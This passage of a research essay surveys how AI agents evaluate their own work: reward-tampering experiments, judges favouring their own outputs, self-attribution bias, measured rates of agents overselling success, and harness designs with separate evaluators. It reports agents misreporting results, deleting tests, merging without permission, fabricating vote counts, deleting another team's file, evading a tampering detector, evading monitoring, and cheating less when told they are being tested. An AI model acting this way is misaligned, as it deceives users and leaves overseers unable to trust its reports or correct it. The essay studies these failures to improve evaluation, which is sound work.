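This argument holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every score. If tampering raised only the score for tampering, the average of that score in the example would be 10 times the fraction of the time the agent tampers, and an agent that already tampered more than half the time would learn to do it more. If tampering replaced every score with a constant, the agent would learn nothing. The method also relies on a supervisor who understands the situation well enough to foresee an action's consequences.

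Uesato and colleagues tested decoupling in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can tamper with the feedback by pushing them. An ordinary reinforcement learner tampered in 78 per cent of episodes and collected almost no apples. An agent that received approval for the action it had just taken tampered in 18 per cent, and decoupling cut this to 6 per cent. An agent that learned from the true rewards, and so had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, also tampered in 6 per cent. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent.

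Most of the improvement therefore came from using approval and not letting the agent plan for future scores, before decoupling was added. Uesato and colleagues expect the size of that effect to depend on the task. They also tried penalising an ordinary learner whenever a trained detector flagged tampering. That agent tampered in 84 per cent of episodes. It had learned to alternate between the blocks and nudge each one a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

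Decoupled approval could not fix the Selfgrade condition, because the method needs a supervisor other than the agent. A model that grades itself can give a high grade to exactly the answer it is grading, so the corruption does not affect all answers equally.

### One model that writes both the code and the tests

Coding models trained with reinforcement learning usually earn reward when their programs pass tests. People have to write those tests, and even carefully prepared collections often have only three to five per problem, so some researchers let the model write its own. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that a model that can't see the program writes tests too general to catch its particular bugs, while a model that can see it can write trivial tests that the program is sure to pass. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program could test only whether an empty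 list stays empty.

Wang and colleagues instead train two models against each other. The coder writes programs, and the tester reads each program and tries to break it. At the start of training, the coder's reward is P, the share of tests its program passes. The tester's reward is ½V + ½(1 − P), where V is the share of its tests that are valid. If one model collected both rewards, its total would be

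P + ½V + ½(1 − P) = ½ + ½P + ½V

A model that writes both the program and its tests gets the highest reward when all the tests are valid and the program passes every one, which it can achieve immediately by writing trivial tests. A separate tester gets a reward of 1 for valid tests that the program fails, but only ½ for valid tests that the program passes.

In one example, the coder had to find all sets of three numbers that add up to a target, without listing the same set twice. Its program passed the human-written tests although it mishandled repeated numbers. After training, the tester produced inputs such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the bug.

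The overall gains were small. Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes and averaged each model's scores over three programming benchmarks. The smallest coder scored 56.95 per cent, compared with 56.23 when it trained on human-written tests and 55.88 when a single model wrote both code and tests. For the largest, the figures were 70.72, 70.37 and 70.39. The single model could not see the program while writing tests, a restriction meant to prevent collusion, so the experiment does not show how often a model would collude if it could.

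Some evidence suggests that the opposing rewards matter more than having two models. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the tester only for writing valid tests, it drifted towards trivial ones and the coder's rewards became inflated, even though the two models were separate. The set-up also depends on a reference solution for every problem, which corrects any wrong answers in the tests. Without one, a tester rewarded for the coder's failures could write tests that require the wrong output.

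### Do judges favour their own work when nothing depends on it?

*Self-preference* is a judge model's tendency to favour its own output over that of other models. In a 2024 study of news summaries, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them.

A judge that prefers its own summary may be right, so later studies counted only the cases in which the judge's own answer was worse. Another problem, identified in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026), is that a model tends to give bad answers to questions that are hard for it, and on those questions it may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better. If it guesses, it will choose its own bad answer about half the time.

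To separate guessing from favouritism, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. In reruns of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons, the judges usually chose the replacement about as often as their own answer. Only 10.4 per cent of the original self-preference remained. In the rerun of the 2024 summary study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's, though this result depends on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were inferior. Some larger models still showed a clear bias, which on a multiple-choice exam was 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23 points for Llama-3.3-70B.

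*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. All ten then scored the selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven scored their own selections higher on average than the other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and dropped two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. An analysis of all ten judges also found no significant average bias, though individual judges differed a lot.

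Other recent studies find a bias that is harder to explain away. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a hidden test. They measured how often each judge passed outputs on criteria those outputs had definitely failed. They divided the judge's rate for its own output by its rate for the output of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5 and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemma 12B and Qwen 235B showed no significant bias. On simple instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were clearly above it.

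GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code in the study, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct. As with self-written tests, the same misreading of a problem may affect both the program and the verdict, so that a model passes its own mistakes but catches those of other models. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains after controlling for difficulty, but the effect of a misreading peculiar to one model could remain too, and it would give the user a wrong verdict just as bias would.

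In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Eight models answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. To avoid penalising a model for writing good answers, the researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank from the other seven. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

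Random error might explain the result for the two Qwen models, because their answers were near the bottom and random errors would tend to move them up towards the middle. It cannot explain the result for GPT-5.6 Terra. The other judges placed Terra's answers between third and fourth on average, so random errors would have moved them down, but Terra placed them between first and second.

The scores were less consistent than the rankings. Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but still ranked them above those of almost all its competitors. It may grade all answers strictly. The grade a model gives its own work therefore does not, by itself, show whether the model favours that work. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so we do not know which judges were most accurate.

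I think the most likely explanation for the difference between these studies is that a model writes answers according to its own idea of a good answer and then judges by the same idea. That would produce a strong effect with medical answers, where style and emphasis vary, and little or none with a list of ready-made sentences. Ansari and colleagues also suspect shared style or preferred kinds of evidence. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard.

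### Judging one's own earlier message

An agent often judges its work in the same conversation in which it did the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by changing only where the same action appeared. In the baseline, the model saw the action in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In a second version, the action appeared as the model's own previous message, followed by a request to rate it. In a third, the model acted and rated the action in a single reply. They tested ten models on code and on computer tasks such as handling email, and all ten showed the bias in at least some settings.

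In one experiment, models proposed fixes for real software problems and rated them, and the project's tests showed which fixes worked. When GPT-5 rated fixes in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working fix had a 0.99 chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. That chance fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated its own previous message, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one reply. Ratings rose more for broken fixes than for working ones, so the bias was greatest for the fixes that a check is meant to catch.

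The effect on individual decisions could be much larger. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve vulnerable code after a hidden instruction had led it to write that code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

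When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, it scored 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. In the coding experiments, the bias was mostly limited to work the model had actually produced, but in some computer tasks it also appeared with other models' actions. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on a fixed set of examples could therefore judge it reliable and later find that it is much worse at checking its own work.

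Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten. In the second experiment by Chae and colleagues, the judges saw each selection labeled as either their own or another language model's. The "own" label alone raised scores by 0.43 points out of seven, whether or not it was true. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for "own" work and lowered them for others' work. The two effects may be similar in size, even though the findings seem to conflict. The tasks also differ, and a judge has more room to be generous about the originality of a story than about a security hole. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and lowered them for feasibility.

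Nobody has established why the position in the conversation matters so much. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to behave as coherent agents may make them rate an action consistently with having just taken it. Allowing more reasoning did not consistently help, and Roytburg and colleagues also got mixed results when they asked judges to reason step by step. Moving the work into a new conversation is easy and avoids this particular bias, but the judges in the medical study favoured their own answers even when position in the conversation did not show who had written them. The experiments by Khullar and colleagues were short, so they do not show how the bias develops over a run of many hours.

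### Revising until the score goes up

In *self-refinement*, a model writes something, scores it, and rewrites it in response to its own comments. The model is not trained on the score, but it revises its work to raise the score, which creates some of the same pressure as training would.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) describes an early experiment of this kind with essays. One language model played both writer and evaluator, with a different prompt for each role, and the writer received the evaluator's comments in the same conversation. People rated the essays by the same criteria. Over repeated revisions, the model's scores diverged from the human ratings, so a rising score was no longer good evidence of a better essay.

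Such drift may also arise without a lenient evaluator. Any score contains some error, and an agent that keeps whichever changes raise the score will keep some that merely exploit the error. An appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that repeatedly revised code to improve an easily computed measure of its performance. The measure improved without any gain on the real task in 73.8 per cent of attempts to speed up programs for graphics chips, and in 46.8 per cent of attempts to improve algorithms. These agents did not score their own work, but an agent that does so and revises to raise its score faces the same problem, and its scores may be too generous to begin with.

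## How often do agents overstate or game their own success?

Published rates range from about one in a thousand coding sessions to more than three in five test runs. Much of the difference comes from whether researchers study real work or tests that include a tempting shortcut. Logs of real work are the better guide to what a user can expect, while the tests show what a model does when cheating is easy. Rates also differ because some studies count only false reports to the user, while others count any forbidden shortcut, whether or not the agent admits to it.

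### Coding sessions from real use

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls it *apparent-success-seeking* when agents create a false impression of success, even after mistakes that the user would want to know about. Selena Zhang of the research lab Transluce looked for this behavior in 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work (*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, 2026). The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from Transluce's own use of agents.

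The study measured two behaviours. An agent *oversells* when it suggests that its work is more complete or better checked than the transcript supports. It *evades monitoring* when it weakens the monitoring or review of its work without the user's permission.

| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

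The study's headline figure of about 2 per cent therefore describes SWE-chat alone. Across both sources, severe overselling occurred in about 1.1 per cent of sessions. The gap between the sources is too large to be chance, but the people, projects and models presumably all differed, and we can't tell from the figures which of these mattered. Selena Zhang also warns against ranking models by these data, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. At the SWE-chat rate, a developer who ran 50 sessions a week would see about one severe case a week.

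In one transcript, a user asked an agent to update a project's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. The agent deleted one test because it could not convert it. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion and added that "most of the core functionality remains intact". The agent then told the user, with a green tick, that it had converted the integration tests, and listed 16 conversions in the file that had held the deleted test. The figure of 16 may well be accurate, but it excludes the test the agent failed to convert, and the report did not mention the deletion. In other sessions, agents merged code into the main version of a project without permission, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

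A language model judged the sessions using a rubric for each behaviour. To draft each rubric, the researchers gave Claude Fable an informal description of the behaviour, some annotated transcripts that contained it, and finished rubrics for unrelated behaviours. Claude Fable expanded the description into a definition, a decision procedure, worked examples from sessions that people had spot-checked, and instructions for the form of the answer. The researchers reviewed the result and rewrote parts by hand. For each transcript, the judge decided whether the behaviour was present, whether that was a tough call, and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if it was flagrant (blatant and persistent, or showing signs of malicious intent) or had serious consequences, such as a destructive action that is hard to reverse.

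While refining the rubrics, the researchers tried above all to avoid false alarms among the severe cases. False alarms matter a great deal when a behaviour is rare. For example, agents might seriously oversell in 100 of 5,000 sessions. A judge that catches 70 of these but also flags 1 per cent of the 4,900 clean sessions would raise 49 false alarms and report a rate of 2.4 per cent. That is close to the true 2 per cent, yet two in five of the flagged sessions are false alarms. A stricter judge raises fewer false alarms but misses more real cases, so the figure of 1.8 per cent is more likely to be too low than too high.

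Automated judges miss cheating in long logs. Yang Liang (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a Meta test in which models had to find the exact commands research agents used to cheat. A typical log had over a million characters and a single cheating command. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and only one other model reached 53. Finding the exact command is harder than deciding whether a session contains cheating, and researchers had inserted the cheating into 128 of the 169 logs. The result is still a reason to treat any rate from a single automated judge as approximate.

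A judge of this kind also compares the agent's claims only with the agent's transcript. The pharmacy agent would have passed, because nothing in its transcript contradicted its report. The Transluce figures cover agents that saw evidence of a shortfall and glossed over it, but not agents whose criteria kept such evidence from appearing. Nobody seems to have measured how common the latter are in real use.

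User complaints cannot fill this gap. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, of which a language model labelled 217 as reward hacking, 87 as faking a metric and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without a problem. People also report only what they notice, so the count misses overstatements that users believed.

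### What agents in the AI Village claimed

The AI Village is a public project that gives AI agents open-ended goals, along with their own computers, internet access and a shared chat. Between April and December 2025, 19 models worked on 16 goals there, including raising money for charity and designing a benchmark and testing themselves on it. The benchmark goal gave the agents about as much control over their own evaluation as an agent can have. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests but had done only a fraction of them, according to Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

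A companion piece, Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, reports that Opus 4 often claimed success after only describing a task or building a web page on which nothing worked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet announced that it had programmed a controller for wheeled robots, though it had run no tests and had no robot. While the agents were pursuing a different goal, people asked for the results of a public vote on whether OpenAI's o3 should remain the agents' leader. o3 made up results in its own favour without checking the votes. Another agent checked and found that nine of the 13 votes were against o3.

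Some mistakes did not make the agent look more successful. Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed software bugs for its own misplaced clicks, and it abandoned a game in which it was doing very well because the page would not scroll, even though there was nothing further down the page.

The project's staff also reviewed 109,000 summaries of the models' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so, for example by reporting a web address that did not exist. This figure is measured per summary rather than per finished task, and most of the false claims in the two pieces came with no stated intention, so it should not be read as the rate of false success.

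In one case, agents built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and offered it to the charity Heifer International, which declined it. Claude Opus 4.1 had the refusal in its notes, along with another agent's claim that the charity's reply amounted to "social proof". Over dozens of emails, its account of the reply became more exaggerated, until it claimed that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it worldwide. A search for stated intentions to deceive finds nothing in this case. o3 had a similar problem with placeholder data. When it could not find real details, it tended to invent plausible ones and later treat them as genuine.

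Tekofsky calls these findings "existence proofs" and cautions against generalising from them. The Village ran one copy of each model, each with its own accumulated memory, so an odd habit may come more from that copy's history than from the model. The agents of late 2025 tended to be more truthful than those of the spring, and both groups are now old.

### Cheating in ordinary capability tests

Capability tests are artificial, but their designers usually want to measure what a model can do rather than whether it cheats, so any cheating in the logs is incidental. CAISI, NIST's AI centre, searched its old evaluation logs for cheating with a language-model tool, and people then confirmed every successful case. Besides the crashed servers that Hamin and Edelman describe, it found a small number of other cases where cheating succeeded.

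In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with changes that would not have worked as real fixes. In one of them, it disabled a built-in check that failed under certain conditions instead of correcting the cause of the failure. On two other tasks, o3 looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. In Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles that each hide a secret string, GPT-5 found the answer in online write-ups three times and o3 did so once.

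Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag from the wording of the puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. Several models also edited the test files in SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the scoring system restores the original files before grading. A low rate of successful cheating may therefore be due more to the test's safeguards than to the model's good behavior.

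The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models attempt to cheat on security tasks much like Cybench's. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a shortcut that falls outside the scope of the task or that the rules explicitly forbid. AISI used an automated monitor to detect attempts and compared the results with examples that people had identified. Every model attempted to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. Each rate has a margin of error of at least two to three points, so the three OpenAI models could be equally prone to cheating, though the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. AISI treats its rates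 as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases, and sees no clear trend as models become more capable.

When the institute asked the models about what they had done, the models did not reliably acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Asking an agent whether it cheated is another form of self-evaluation and seems to have the same weaknesses. The models' written reasoning was not much more helpful, since it often did not discuss the action. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

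Agents may behave more extremely when a task cannot be solved honestly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that had accidentally been given impossible tasks tried to deceive the automated scorer.

### Tests with a shortcut built in

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in a well-known set of coding and command-line tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent used one. This avoids relying on human readers or language-model judges, but it can detect only the planted exploits, and how often agents use them depends on how tempting they are.

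The newest rates by model come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models, including these:

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
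| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test that puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a store of software files that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing boundaries, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, so the rates cover more than false reports of success.

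The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance. The order near the top is less certain, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent, the same as a model that cheated in one of every 25 runs of each scenario. A user whose work resembled that one scenario would see the first model cheat far more often than the second. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

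*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a benchmark still in development at Goodhart Labs, whose environments are *honeypots*, meaning set-ups that invite cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30 per cent of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in about 10 per cent. These numbers are quite different from those in Gray Swan's test, where the two models tied. A model's cheating rate depends on the test, so a rate from one test can't simply be applied to a new task.

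### When the model is told that it is being tested

Fable 5.2's average cheating rate of 10 per cent came almost entirely from two environments. In one environment where it cheated, peralice added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

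Suppose that the first pair of numbers shows how Fable 5.2 behaves when it does and does not believe it is in a test. If it recognises a share s of runs as tests, the measured rate of cheating, in per cent, is

7s + 34(1 − s)

If the model recognises a tester's set-up as a test nine times out of ten, the tester would measure a rate of 9.7 per cent. In ordinary work that the model mistakes for a test only one time in ten, the rate would be 31.3 per cent. The tester's measurement would be correct but of very little use for predicting what users will see. Fable 5.1's rate is far worse, but it would stay between 53 and 57 per cent however often the model thought it was being tested, so its measured rate would be a much better guide to its behaviour in ordinary work.

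These numbers illustrate the problem but do not show how often Fable 5.2 cheats in practice. They come from one environment, which peralice chose because the model cheated there, and from the added line that had seemed most telling in earlier work. The 34 per cent is also a test result, and the model may have recognised some of those runs as tests without being told. If so, its rate outside tests would be higher.

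The experiment also does not prove that Fable 5.2 hides bad behaviour from testers. The added line also indicates that behaviour counts, in a task where the model might otherwise have assumed that only the score mattered. The model may just have understood better what people wanted. Either way, the low rate depends on a line that users do not normally put in their prompts. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and dropped the post's original title, which described the model as paranoid.

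Fable 5.2 was less honest than it first appeared. In the few runs that the grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the differences changed what the solution did. The explanations were so convincing that peralice at first thought these runs were false alarms. The model also cheated on a separate coding task, which had exploitable flaws but was not a honeypot, by moving work outside the part of the program that the test measured and tailoring its solution to the test cases. peralice suspects that Fable 5.2 makes false claims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and has improved mainly at avoiding recognisable honeypots.

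Logs of real use largely avoid this difficulty, which is one of Selena Zhang's reasons for studying them, but they may not avoid it completely. By late 2025, agents in the AI Village often assumed they were in training or a test, even while sending emails to real people.

### Is it cheating if the rule was unclear?

Some of the behaviour in these counts might be a fair reading of a vague instruction. The best recent evidence for this objection is a chess experiment in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026). It repeated an earlier test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played against a strong chess program. According to the prompt, the test would measure "your ability to play chess" and only a win would score. Astra used a chess engine to choose its moves in all 20 games. It won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

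OpenAI trains Astra to use tools, and the prompt did not forbid them, so "your ability" could include anything it can do with the available software. Hoang therefore added a file that defined that phrase as the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not mention engines. Astra read it at the start of all five new games, never used the engine, and lost every game.

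Hoang then looked for the smallest change that would work, trying 41 versions of the prompt three times each and then testing the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" cut engine use to one game in ten. Three short definitions that mentioned reasoning each cut it to none in ten, while "Your own knowledge" left it at three in ten. These samples are small, and an agent that used the engine in 45 per cent of games would still have a one-in-twenty chance of going five games without it. But the drop from 20 out of 20 is much too large to be luck. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, which tried four scenarios on OpenAI and Anthropic models, also found that the results changed a lot with the wording.

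The experiment shows that Astra was not determined to win at any cost. It accepted certain defeat once the rule was clear, although nothing prevented it from using the engine. Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one, and that tests should distinguish the two. CAISI's flag guesses may be similar to the chess games, since many people would also guess if the rules didn't forbid it. The UK institute also thinks genuine misunderstanding may explain why models often described their shortcuts as allowed.

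However, a change of behaviour after a clarification does not prove that Astra had misunderstood the prompt. It might have known what the testers wanted and exploited the loose wording. The testers could check by showing the original prompt to a fresh copy of the model, before any game, and asking whether it permits an engine. If the copy usually answered no, an honest misreading would be unlikely. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that older models disavowed cheating strategies when asked, even though they used such strategies in their tasks, so they did seem to know the difference. Astra's failure to mention the engine is also some evidence against an honest misreading, because a player who thinks an engine is allowed has no reason to leave it out. But the prompt did not ask Astra to describe how it played, so the omission is weaker evidence than a false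 statement would be.

The objection is weak when applied to false reports. If an agent says that a reviewer approved the work when none did, or that its code contains numbers it doesn't, the report is false however one reads the user's request. The ambiguity therefore casts more doubt on rates like Gray Swan's and the UK institute's, which include many kinds of shortcut, than on the Transluce figures for overselling.

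The original score is wrong as a measure of how well Astra plays chess, whichever explanation is right. Better wording helps, but Hoang could try 41 wordings and see which worked. As Brendan Long replied to Hoang, someone using an agent for practical work has to know before asking that it will do what they meant.

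## What has to be separated, and how is it done?

Agents overstate their success often enough that developers commonly add a separate evaluator, but the degree of separation varies widely. One evaluator may be separate only because it starts a new conversation, while another may run on a different model, use criteria written by a person, and inspect the results directly.

### Six kinds of separation

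| What is separate | Failure it blocks | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the evaluator starts without the executor's conversation | Leniency towards one's own previous message | Tastes and mistakes that come from the model itself |
| Model: a different model gives the verdict | Favouring one's own style, and misreadings peculiar to one model | Mistakes that many models share |
| Author: someone other than the executor writes the criteria | Criteria that the work cannot fail | Shortcuts that meet the wording, and cases the author forgot |
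| Timing: the criteria are final before the work starts | Choosing the measure or the pass mark after seeing the result | Criteria that were weak from the start |
| Evidence: the evaluator inspects the results itself | False or selective reports | Wrong criteria, correctly applied |
| Authority: only the evaluator can accept the work | Stopping early, or ignoring a bad verdict | Mistaken approvals |

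An evaluator can have most of these separations and still miss the most important fault. Suppose the pharmacy agent decides before it starts that every pharmacy it finds must have correct opening hours. A different model, in a new conversation, then checks each entry against the pharmacy's website, and the agent cannot finish without that model's approval. Five of the six separations are in place, but the result is still 38 out of 38 because the agent's own criterion covers only the pharmacies it found. Having someone else set the criterion is not enough either. If the editor supplies the register of 52 pharmacies but leaves the checking to the agent, the agent could invent hours for the other 14 and report 52 out of 52.

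*Grading*, a practitioner's guide, recommends two of these separations for any independent review: the reviewer should have access to the evidence, and the agent that produced the work should not be able to change the acceptance criteria. According to the guide, a separate session only makes the reviewer less dependent on the executor's account.

The guide also gives a case in which fixing the criteria early would be a mistake. A customer-support team wants a dashboard that ranks cases by priority, but it has not decided whether a routine question due in 20 minutes should come before a new outage that affects several customers. A test that requires the outage to come first would settle the question before anyone had thought about it. The guide suggests building both versions, watching support staff use them, and writing the test once the team has decided.

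Developers can also combine several checks. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a theory paper on personal agents that work for one user over a long period, has a formula for what the checks achieve together. If check k detects a false claim with probability sₖ, and the checks fail independently of one another, a false claim escapes all K of them with probability

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_K)

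The paper proves that the rate of gaming cannot exceed this product, provided that an agent never profits from a false claim that a check detects. Three checks that each catch 60 per cent of false claims would together miss 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent. Several cheap checks can catch more false claims than one better check for the same total price. Four $1 checks that each catch half of all false claims would together miss 6.25 per cent, while a single $4 check that catches 90 per cent would miss 10 per cent.

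This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose that for 30 per cent of false claims, the executor leaves the evidence against the claim out of its report, and that all three checks use only the report. Each check could still catch 60 per cent of false claims overall, but together they would miss just over 30 per cent, about five times as many as the formula predicts. A fourth check would hardly help unless it used a different source of evidence.

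### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic's harness for building whole applications combines several kinds of separation. Rajasekaran (2026), an engineer on the company's Labs team, describes it in *Harness design for long-running application development*.

The work began with web pages. An executor agent designed a page and an evaluator agent graded it on design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The evaluator opened the live page in a browser, took screenshots and wrote a critique. The executor then refined the design or started again in a different style. Runs went through five to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. Scores generally rose before levelling off, although Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

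Both agents had the criteria from the start, and even the first version of a page, made before any feedback, was noticeably better than one from an agent with no criteria. Some of the improvement therefore came from telling the executor what good work looks like, which does not require a second agent. The wording of the criteria also had side effects, such as designs converging on a particular look when the criteria included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality".

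Rajasekaran used three agents to build whole applications, all running Claude Opus 4.5. One of them, the planner, expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. Rajasekaran instructed it to be ambitious about features but to leave out technical detail, because a mistake at this stage would affect all the later work. The planner turned a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games into a list of 16 features, to be built in ten stages.

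The executor and the evaluator negotiate a new contract before each stage, so the level editor's 27 criteria covered only one of the ten stages. To negotiate, one agent writes a file and the other replies in the same file or a new one. One criterion in the project was that a user can drag the mouse to fill a rectangle with a chosen tile.

The executor then builds the feature, checks its own work and hands it over. The evaluator tests the running program through Playwright, a browser-control tool, and also tests the server and the database. In one test, the rectangle tool failed because it placed tiles only where the drag started and ended. Another test failed because the server parsed the word "reorder" in a request as an animation frame number. An evaluator that read only the executor's summary would probably have missed both faults.

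The evaluator also scores each stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The stage fails if any score is below the minimum for that criterion. This stops an attractive interface from making up for a broken feature, as it could if the evaluator averaged the scores. For example, scores of 9, 9, 9 and 3 average 7.5, which would pass if the required average were 7.

Rajasekaran gave the same prompt to a single agent and to the full harness:

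| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Result | The editors opened, but nothing in the game responded to the controls | A playable game, with some faulty physics and a wall too high to jump |

The harness produced a working game and the single agent did not, but the harness took 18 times as long and cost 22 times as much. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. The harness also had a planner and far more computing time, each setup was run only once, and the person who built the harness judged the results. A fairer comparison would give the single agent the same $200, either to revise its own work or to make 22 separate attempts.

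In a later run, Rajasekaran switched to Claude Opus 4.6, dropped the division into stages, and had the evaluator test the program after each long round of building. The agents built a music-production program in three hours and 50 minutes for $124.70. The three rounds of evaluation cost $10.39, or 8 per cent of the total, and the two rounds of rebuilding cost $42.77, about a third, so most of the expense of having an evaluator came from fixing the problems it found. In the first round, it found that users could not move clips along the timeline, and in the second, that the record button lit up without recording anything. Rajasekaran considers the evaluator unnecessary for tasks that a newer model handles reliably alone.

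### Who writes the contract?

The contract is final before the work starts, but it does not have a separate author, because it begins as the executor's proposal.

There are good reasons to involve the executor in setting the criteria. The planner's specification is deliberately general, so someone has to turn "a level editor" into testable behaviour, and the executor has a plan for building the feature. The resulting criteria were precise enough for the executor to act on the evaluator's findings without further investigation.

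The main risk is omission, because a reviewer who starts from someone else's list can easily judge the items on it without noticing what is missing. If the executor's proposal didn't mention saving a level and reopening it, the evaluator might approve 27 clear and demanding criteria and never test whether saving works. The evaluator can compare the proposal with the specification, but the specification is written only in general terms. And because the agents negotiate until they agree, an evaluator that gives way easily will end up with the executor's list. Rajasekaran does not report how often the evaluator changed a proposal, so we do not know how much it contributed to the final criteria.

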